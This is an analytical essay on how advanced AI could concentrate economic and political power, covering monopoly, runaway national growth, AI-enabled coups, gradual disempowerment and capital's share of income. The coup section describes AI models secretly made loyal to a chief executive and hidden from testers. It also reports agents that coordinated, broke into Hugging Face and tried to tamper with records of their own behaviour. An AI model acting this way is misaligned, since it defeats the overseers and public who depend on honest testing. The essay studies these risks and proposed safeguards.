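In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the example of a factory that can make all the world's ping-pong balls. A second factory would be a waste, and competition between the two would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would recover the cost of building. AI looks similar because training a model is very expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. AI may also have a network effect, in which more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users.

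Goldstein and Salib reject both comparisons. They argue that matching a leading model six months later costs a fraction of what the leader spent, partly because capability follows a power law, so each further improvement requires a multiple of the previous spending. If spending ten times as much on training cuts a model's errors by 10%, a model trained for $100 million will make only about 11% more errors than one trained for $1 billion. Training methods also keep getting more efficient, which lowers the cost of catching up.

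Goldstein and Salib respond to the concern about network effects by arguing that user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce input is well-made environments, which engineers can build without millions of users. Goldstein and Salib would therefore leave the market alone for now, since the hope of some monopoly profit also gives companies a reason to innovate.

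This is a good argument against natural monopoly, and events have so far supported it. When Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors, and many companies overtook it within little more than a year. But Goldstein and Salib deliberately limit their argument to the market for models, so it doesn't cover chips or cloud computing.

Followers probably keep up so cheaply in part by learning from the leader's products. For a company to match a $1 billion model six months later for $100 million through better methods alone, those methods would have to halve the cost about every 55 days, which seems too fast to sustain. Followers can also train on answers bought from the leader, and they sometimes get ideas about what to try from its announcements. A leader that wanted to dominate its rivals could stop selling and stop announcing, but it would give up a great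 deal of revenue. That loss would strongly deter a company, but perhaps deter a government less.

Moreover, a competitive market doesn't rule out a decisive lead. A follower six months behind is close enough to keep prices down today. If AI later allowed output to double every 30 days, the same six months would put the leader 64 times ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made a similar argument from historical cases, against people who thought that gradual progress would keep rivals level. (He promised a significantly improved version after readers criticised it, so it is best to treat his cases as suggestive.)

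Drexler's later picture of AI as many separate services weakens a different part of the argument, because if many companies contribute to progress, no single project is likely to leap ahead by improving itself in isolation. He also argued that a world that already had strong AI defences could withstand a dangerous newcomer. This is reassuring about the second or third superintelligent system, but less so about whoever builds the defences, or about a government that can order all the companies on its territory to work together.

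Spreading the technology makes it harder for one party to dominate, but it may also make a race more dangerous. In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom warned that publishing source code and scientific results could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. Gubrud's analysis supports this concern, since he expected the worst instability between near-equals.

### Growing past everyone else

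In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. He calls the essay speculative.

Davidson's argument depends on growth that keeps speeding up. Ordinary exponential growth wouldn't widen the leader's relative advantage, since if two economies both double every 30 years, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Today a rich country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI and robots it could, and the added labour would produce still more output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that growth could accelerate if doubling every input more than doubles output, because each round of reinvestment would then bring faster growth than the last. Epoch AI also warns that other bottlenecks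 could appear once labour is no longer scarce, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

His model makes each country's growth rate proportional to its size. With Y₀ as starting output, t as time and k as a constant, output is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one country starts with an output of 2, another starts with 1, and k is 0.01 per year. At first they grow by 2% and 1% a year. The larger country's output is three times the smaller's after 25 years, six times after 40, and 51 times after 49. In year 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can't hold for long. But the example shows how a modest lead could become a huge one without theft or violence.

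The first objection Davidson considers is about trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone got AGI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson thinks the United States might get there, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. That figure works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, since eight times a 25% share would be 200%. But Britain's share peaked at roughly a tenth, so its rapid growth from a small base is weak evidence that a country could pass 50%. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

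The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that if a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have the same share of world output. This assumes that everyone loses equally, but a country cut off from chips might lose more than its trading partners. He is more persuasive when he suggests that the leader could withdraw from trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to withdraw.

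Davidson rightly finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what leaders have to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The copying would be hard to stop because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. An American monopolist might keep most of the profit, but if American companies competed, much of it might go to the Germans. Either way, the robots and their successors would be in Germany.

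To prevent this, a government would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Current American policy is mixed. Export controls on chips slow diffusion to China, but the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a plan for global dominance through technology exports, which would spread some of the technology along with American influence. Davidson thinks a determined effort to block diffusion might come from democracies allied against authoritarian states, or from a small group that had seized power at home. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrecy would become easier once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no employee would have secrets to leak. That might protect software, but a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart.

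Another objection is that members of a winning bloc would have reason to fear each other. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that expect this might refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country would have a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

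A leader could also make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space that nobody yet owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Without new resources, the others would eventually catch up, once the leader ran out of technology to discover. But if a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system, its share would no longer depend on staying ahead in technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the solar system.

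Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and concludes that it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He has since said that he finds this more plausible, because a company might have AI well beyond AGI before it started building. At the annual doubling he expects soon after AGI, however, the company would have less than $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, and would catch up by then only if the rest of the world did not grow and nobody, including its own government, intervened.

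## Would rulers and owners still need other people?

If a government wanted to stop Davidson's runaway company, it would need people to sign the order, deliver it and perhaps break down a door. Any of them could refuse, which matters just as much when the government itself is breaking the law. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not remove the lawmakers, who voted to end martial law, and it was over in about six hours.

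Rulers need officials to collect taxes, owners need workers, and countries need foreign suppliers. Because these people can stop cooperating, they have some informal oversight even if they have no vote and own no shares. They would lose that oversight if machines did their work.

The number of people a ruler needs makes a large difference. If a plot requires *n* people, and each independently goes along with it with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is

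pⁿ

If each person in a plot has a 95% chance of staying with it, a plot that needs fifty people has about an 8% chance of keeping them all, while one that needs five has a 77% chance. Real conspirators don't decide independently, because officers watch what other officers do, so a coup can gain or lose support very quickly. But a plot that needs fewer people is easier to organise and hide.

This check is limited, because being needed protects people only if they can refuse and survive. Soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, and slave owners depended heavily on people they treated appallingly.

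### A coup with almost no conspirators

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that once AI is more capable than people, a tiny group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, and would no longer need human supporters.
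- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project could have systems built that pass security tests but take his side when it matters.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could have AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could use it to gather power until a coup became possible.

In one possible scenario based on secret loyalty, AI systems do nearly all the research at a leading company, so the chief executive can give them orders without a human team noticing. He tells them to make the next model loyal to him and to hide this from the company's testers. That model helps to train its successor and passes the loyalty on. Some years later, the army tests robots and command software that run on a descendant of the model, finds nothing wrong, and buys them. One night the robots occupy the parliament, the broadcasters and the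 military's communications centre, and nobody except the chief executive has knowingly taken part.

For the plot to succeed, the hidden loyalty must survive years of use by customers and scrutiny by researchers eager to find it, and the army must depend heavily on one supplier. The machines must also obey, which isn't guaranteed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. That should worry anyone planning a coup, but the public would be no better off if the robots ignored the plotter and did something else.

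The proposed safeguards match the three risk factors fairly closely. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to set principles for official use of advanced AI, buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and oversee AI projects more closely. They want the projects to audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has sole access.

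Having several suppliers seems the most robust of these measures, because it works even if one audit fails. The rules are harder to get right, because a robot soldier that must obey the law has to determine that night whether the president's decree is lawful, but South Korea's Constitutional Court did not rule on Yoon's conduct until April 2025. A simple ban on using force against legislators would be easier to apply, though a plotter could look for ways around it. The heads of state and company executives whom these safeguards are meant to restrain are among the people who would have to adopt them.

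### If AI research speeds up

Most of these safeguards take years to set up. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen if an intelligence explosion left much less time. In this scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. They focus on software improvements because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips require factories.

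Whether progress would accelerate depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but further improvements become harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset this difficulty, and progress speeds up. At exactly 1 the pace is steady, and below 1 it slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

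They acknowledge that the data are limited and the models are highly simplified. The largest doubt is about computing power, which researchers need to run experiments. A software explosion may be impossible if those experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. People with secret access to the best systems could, for example, use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power. They cite *AI-Enabled Coups* for this last point, so their paper does not independently confirm it. They also give reasons for doubt. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman at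 everything, which would leave time to respond, and the technology might spread quickly enough to keep rivals in check.

### Losing influence without a coup

The same checks could disappear without anybody plotting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that they need human work to function. This dependence may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

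In their account, governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments still depend on citizens for most of their tax revenue, and one that treats its people too badly risks mutiny in its police and army, whose members come from the same population. Even routine law enforcement depends on officials who use their judgment. AI could do the taxable work, the policing and eventually much of the work of drafting and interpreting laws.

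Each step could look like an improvement. A tax office that automates its assessments makes fewer mistakes and takes fewer bribes. Police who can predict unrest can prevent both riots and protests. Legislators start asking an AI system to explain the law because nobody has time to read it. Kulveit and colleagues think crime might fall and public services improve while elections continue as before. But politicians would understand less and less of what the government was doing, and would lose less by ignoring voters. At the extreme, people might be unable to secure even food and shelter.

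Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment may leave nobody in charge. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI whether or not their leaders want to, and even the owners could eventually lose control of what they own. For example, a company that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human commanders fears one with faster machines.

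The state could respond by taxing the machines and paying everybody an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could shift the problem instead of solving it. People who once supported the government through their taxes would depend on it for their living, which would give the government leverage over them. Even if the payment began as unconditional, the government could add conditions unless the public was able to stop it. This is one argument for giving citizens control of capital as well as cash.

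Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind depict a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that a sociologically realistic forecast would include feedback that slows the process as well as feedback that speeds it up. People respond to what they expect. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people's expectation that machines will replace them could lead to strikes, new parties and laws long before the machines are able to do so.

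This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the story unfolds, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answered that companies gaining from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička shows that conflict is likely, but not that workers would win it. His argument does suggest that timing matters, because a general strike is a serious threat while employers still need the workers, but ten years later it might save employers money.

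### What happened in countries with oil

Some rulers already need their citizens less than others do. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy to rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or minerals instead of from taxing people's work. Political scientists have long argued that such wealth can leave a population poor and powerless, an idea known as the resource curse.

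Suppose twelve years of schooling cost the state $120,000 per child and raise the taxes that child later pays by $200,000. A ruler who cares only about revenue would build the school. If machines take over the work its graduates would have done and the extra tax falls to $20,000, the same ruler would close it. Drago and Laine argue that somebody powerful still has to find it worthwhile to pay for the school, even if parents will always want human teachers.

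The evidence for an oil "curse" is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

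So a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' taxes may still look after them. But Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend according to the threats they face, and Oman's government was fighting a left-wing rebellion in the Dhofar region when its welfare programme began. If fear of revolt made Oman's government generous, an AI-run security force that could prevent revolts would remove that reason for generosity.

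Norway is the best counterexample. It has one of the highest standards of living in the world, and its state-owned investment fund, built from oil income, held over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They take this as a reason to strengthen institutions before AGI arrives.

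They also suggest that a warning sign will be government budgets that start to look like those of resource-rich states. Their own figures show why this is a poor test. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, and minerals provide about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the five poorest countries in the world. The shares are nearly the same, so something else must explain most of the difference between the countries.

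A commenter on the version of *The Intelligence Curse* posted to LessWrong, an online forum, also objects that Norway and Congo differ in so many ways that comparing them can't prove good institutions made the difference. That is correct, which is why the comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea is more informative. Economists also dispute a separate version of the resource curse, in which resource booms crowd out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in Norway, Australia and Chile doesn't support it, but he doesn't address how resource money affects politics.

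Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to educate people for whatever comes next, while AI would keep improving. Oil states also still need people to guard the palace and run the ministries. Even Equatorial Guinea's president has needed loyal soldiers, so his record may understate how badly a fully automated state could treat people. Norway also needs its workers and gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its success can't show that a democracy would survive if its citizens contributed nothing.

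### Would the vote be enough?

Existing welfare states offer a more ordinary reason for hope. Rich democracies pay pensions to tens of millions of people who will never work again, and they support many others who can't work. Politicians are often afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote, which gives governments a reason to look after people who aren't economically useful.

This is good evidence against the cruder claim that people without useful labour get nothing, but weaker evidence about a society in which nobody's labour is useful. Today's pensioners paid taxes for decades, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. More importantly, the vote has force because officials count the ballots honestly, incumbents who lose leave office, and soldiers won't help them stay. If machines replace those officials and soldiers, whether a pensioner's vote has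 any force depends on whoever directs the machines.

Abundance would make it easier to be generous. If output grew a thousandfold, as in Drexler's example, a tenth of one percent of it would equal everything the world produces now. Even a fairly selfish elite might give that much away. People could then live very comfortably, with access to almost everything but no oversight of the elite, for as long as the elite remained willing to give.

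AI might also make the checks stronger. A court with a good AI system could read every document a ministry produced in a year, and a citizen who can't afford a lawyer could use AI to challenge an unlawful decision. Chan and colleagues propose that governments buy AI tools designed to help each branch check the others, publish key information about the AI systems they use, and require those systems to follow the law. They also want citizens and civil society to have AI that can detect, document and contest abuses, and to get it early enough to matter.

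That last condition is the hardest to meet. If a ministry's system is two years ahead of the court's, the judges may be checking something they can't understand. If both use the same company's model, a hidden loyalty in it would compromise both. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use the powers they propose for slowing AI research to hold back every company except a favoured one. AI can probably strengthen courts and citizens a great deal, but only if somebody gives them good systems before the executive or a developer gets far ahead.

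### Countries that don't need to trade

Countries can also restrain each other by refusing to trade. A country that invades its neighbour may lose its customers and its supplies of food, fuel or chips. Nanofactories would weaken that restraint by letting countries make more of what they need. In a 2005 essay for the think tank IEET, Mike Treder predicted that self-sufficient countries would need to worry only about their military security.

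Treder expected a dangerous arms race to follow. Nuclear programmes need large industrial sites that outsiders can watch, whereas a nanofactory could test a weapon cheaply and make huge numbers of it overnight. No government would know how strong its neighbours were. Treder accepted that this uncertainty could make leaders cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to strike first. Losing trade could also cause trouble within countries. China was then receiving more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment, and he feared violent unrest if foreigners stopped paying for Chinese goods.

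A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a government thinks it has a probability *p* of winning a war, would gain *G* if it did, would spend *c* on fighting and would lose trade worth *T*. If it cares only about money, it attacks when

pG > c + T

Let *p* be one half, *G* $400 billion, *c* $100 billion and *T* $150 billion. The expected gain is $200 billion and the cost is $250 billion, so the government does not attack. If nanofactories reduce *T* to zero, the cost falls to $100 billion and attacking becomes profitable. But nanofactories should also reduce *G*, because there is little point in conquering a country for goods you can make at home. If *G* falls to $150 billion, the expected gain is $75 billion, which is less than the $100 billion cost, so the government stays at peace even with no trade to lose.

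Treder may therefore be right about trade but wrong about war. That depends largely on what would still be worth taking. Land, energy and rare materials would keep their value, and there would still be reason to eliminate a rival who might strike first, so the instability that worried Gubrud would remain. Trade has never been a dependable restraint on war either, since Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners in 1914.

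His argument about dependence is more persuasive when applied to pressure short of war. Sanctions work only on a country that needs something from abroad, so a self-sufficient dictatorship could ignore them, and outsiders would lose one of their few ways to help its citizens. For now, AI is making countries more dependent on each other, because every developer relies on a supply chain that runs through several of them. Treder also feared that factions within a country could arm themselves and break it apart. If nanofactories spread widely enough for that, governments would have trouble with people who no longer needed the state.

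### How specialists rank the danger

Researchers have no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate the risk, so they have asked specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 of them completed all three rounds.

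The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no further measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

Power centralisation came fourth by average severity in the first case, scoring 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order of the four means little. The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%. Their estimate fell to 11% with practical measures in place. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list,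 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup, because the category also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a lasting authoritarian regime, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower threshold. The experts may therefore have had quite different events in mind.

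The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some participants had nominated themselves, all were specialists in AI risk, and each rated severity only in areas they knew well. Saeri and colleagues point out that such experts often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and they disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The study is decent evidence that specialists take power centralisation as seriously as AI-enabled weapons, though it is a poor guide to how likely that outcome is. One participant thought the problem would persist because the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits.

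## Would markets spread the benefits without any policy?

A company rarely keeps all the gains from a new technology. Rivals copy it, prices fall, and workers with better tools can earn more. If the same happened with advanced AI and nanotechnology, most people would benefit even if a few companies owned the machines at first. But wages have risen with technology partly because machines needed workers.

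In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can fully replace labour, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time, or to their heirs. They think only heavy taxes on the rich, coordinated worldwide, would prevent this.

### Why machines have raised wages so far

The essay takes its title from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, so the gap widens until a war or a spendthrift heir narrows it.

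Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as a barber's scissors or the equipment in a factory. People have only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As owners save and buy more hammers, each hammer earns less, while the people who can swing them become more valuable and earn higher wages. Perhaps for this reason, the capital share of total income (the part that goes to owners of capital instead of workers) has historically stayed between 20% and 40% in developed countries, although one American measure recently reached 44%.

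A robot that can do everything a worker does breaks this pattern. It doesn't need anyone to operate it, and other robots can repair it, so the thousandth robot may be nearly as useful as the tenth. Owners can then keep adding robots without lowering their returns very much.

### What happens when capital grows sixteenfold

Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is about 0.5. A standard formula for output, Y, made with capital K and labour L is

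Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *a* is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If employers pay workers and owners of capital what each adds to output, then

capital income / labour income = [a/(1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

When capital receives one third of all income, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5. If capital per worker then grows sixteenfold and σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio quadruples to 2 and capital receives two thirds of all income. If σ is instead 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 1/32 and capital receives about 3%. When σ is exactly 1, the first formula takes a different form and the shares never change.

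| Elasticity (σ) | Output per worker | Wages | Total income of capital owners | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 0.13 times | 3% |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 8 times | 67% |

Wages roughly double whether σ is 0.5 or 2, but the owners' income falls by 87% in one case and rises eightfold in the other. Wages can therefore rise even as capital's share of income rises. Trammell and Patel accept that absolute wages might be very high even in a fully automated economy, and their argument is about who gets most of the new wealth.

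A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. This is strong evidence against Piketty's account of history but much weaker evidence about the future, because every machine in those studies needed people somewhere in its supply chain.

### Who owns the machines

If most income came from capital, the distribution of income would start to look like the distribution of wealth, which is far more unequal. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than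 they own.

Even 0.75 may be too low a forecast for income, because people own different kinds of capital. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house near Kansas City contributes nothing to building robots. Shares in companies are more likely to gain from automation. In 2023, American households' holdings of public shares were divided as follows:

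| Households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned public shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

This gives a Gini coefficient of at least 0.9 or so, and probably more, since the richest 1% do not hold equal amounts.

Many of the fastest-growing companies don't sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% today, and their owners are usually richer than public shareholders. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to companies whose value lies in secret or hard-to-assess technology. Large investors can pay experts to examine such a company, but small investors can't, and publishing the details would help competitors. Ordinary savers get some exposure because public companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones such as OpenAI. AI might also help small investors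 buy into private firms by making it cheaper to value a secretive company or to pool small savings.

Small differences in returns and saving would then compound. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes. One earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, while the other earns 8% and reinvests half. After 50 years, the first fortune has grown 117-fold and the second sevenfold. Today the second family's children could narrow the gap by working, and the first family's saving would help raise those children's wages. In a fully automated economy, neither would do much to narrow the gap.

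Poor countries would have a similar problem. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Much of their labour is poorly used, so importing modern equipment and methods makes their workers much more productive. If labour no longer matters, they lose this advantage, and countries' incomes stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. For example, if people in one country own $200,000 of machinery each, people in another own $10,000, and all of it earns 20%, their incomes are $40,000 and $2,000. If they reinvest at the same rate, both countries get richer, but the first stays twenty times as rich as the second.

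Owning oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have (about half in South Africa). Robot factories could also move to poor countries, since they wouldn't depend on skilled local workers. That would raise those countries' output, but most of the profit would go to owners abroad.

### Would the owners end up with everything?

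The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but doubts that the share would reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) points out that people keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation, the value that machines lose each year, plus the reward savers want for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year. If the return drops below that total, accumulation stops and labour keeps its remaining share.

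The earlier formula shows how this could happen. Suppose σ is 2 and machines at first earn 15% a year before depreciation, a return that falls towards a floor of 5% as capital grows. If depreciation is 5% and savers want 4%, they need 9%, so they stop adding capital once it has grown about sixfold, and the capital share settles at 56%. But if better robots doubled the return at every stage, the floor would be 10%, the return would never fall to 9%, and the capital share would climb towards 100%. A modest change in productivity can therefore determine whether workers eventually get nearly half of all income or almost none.

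Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes machines obsolete faster. He thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, which would raise the required return to 33% or more. This is a serious obstacle for an investor but a weaker one for the whole economy, because the old chips lose value when newer ones do more for the same price, not because they wear out. Each dollar saved buys more computing power than before, so the useful stock of capital can keep growing even as owners write off old machines.

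The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks this kind of analysis misses the point, because Trammell and Patel assume that machines have already replaced labour. He is right about their premise, but Albrecht is asking how an economy would get there, which matters to anyone who lives through the transition. The capital share might spend decades at 60% or 70%, with most people still working. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive. They mention a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058, but much of the recent progress came after that survey.

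### Cheaper AI and the people who can't buy it

People also gain from technology as customers. In *Scarcity, regulation, and the abundance society*, Desai and Lemley (2023) describe how high profits attract competitors, who push prices down towards the cost of production.

AI prices have followed this pattern closely in some respects. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 to read a million tokens, or fragments of words. In July 2024 it offered GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with similar or better scores on several standard tests, for 15 cents, a fall of 99.5% in sixteen months. That is the fall in price for a fixed level of ability, and a customer who always wants the newest model may spend more every year. Goldstein and Salib's argument about cheap imitation helps explain why no developer could keep the old price.

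The companies that sell AI may keep only a small part of what it is worth. Trammell and Patel acknowledge in a footnote that most of the profit from new technologies has gone to the owners of whatever people use alongside them. Railways, for example, did more for the merchants who shipped goods by rail than for the railways' owners. The same pattern with AI would be bad for AI developers' shareholders, but it would do little for people without capital, because the profit would still go to owners.

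By 2026, renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost more than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were much faster, because better models could do more valuable work on the same hardware. Competition between developers can make each answer very cheap while the owners of scarce chips charge more. Owners of energy or land could also charge more for the same reason.

Falling prices also help only those who have something to spend. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, replied to the essay that open markets would do far more good than redistribution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually favours markets, calls this a terrible answer for a world where wages fall to zero. He says prices would drop and quality would rise, "and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway". If a nanofactory made a winter coat for $2, a person with no job, savings or benefits still couldn't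 buy one. Most people have family or a government that would help, but that help would come from outside the market.

### Work that people want other people to do

Wages need not fall to zero if customers want a human to do the work. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, made this argument in a reply to Trammell and Patel. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he expects people to keep preferring human-made content and human connection even if AI can do every job. Thompson sells his own writing, so he has a stake in this, and he concedes in *AI and the Human Condition* that his view might be "wishful thinking".

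There are still good reasons to take the idea seriously. Many people would rather hear a frightening diagnosis from a doctor than from a screen, and might pay for that even if a machine had done all the tests. If machines made everything else very cheap, people could spend most of their money on the few things still scarce. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could rise if human work remained essential for some important goods and services.

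Some doubt that human work would remain essential. Their argument holds even if some jobs remain, as long as machines offer substitutes close enough that people don't shift their spending towards the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Most people, for example, listen to far more recordings than live concerts, even though the two are different. New machine-made products would also keep appearing and compete for the same money. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has good data on how much extra people would pay for a human teacher, nurse or lawyer in a world with excellent artificial ones.

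Another common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because her own time is better spent operating. In the same way, people might do whatever the machines were too busy to do. But the principle guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that people will earn any particular wage. If a company can rent a robot for 20 cents an hour, it won't pay a person more than that for the same work. That could still be a decent income if food and housing became equally cheap, but it would be a terrible one if companies were bidding for the same land and electricity to run data centres and robot factories.

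### Do great fortunes last?

Inequality has also had limits because heirs spend their fortunes and founders of new companies overtake the old rich. Trammell and Patel expect both to become less common. If AI systems start the new companies, the profits go to whoever owns the AI. Rich families already use trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money quickly, and AI might make such commitments easier to enforce. An heir who squandered a fortune would have no way to earn it back.

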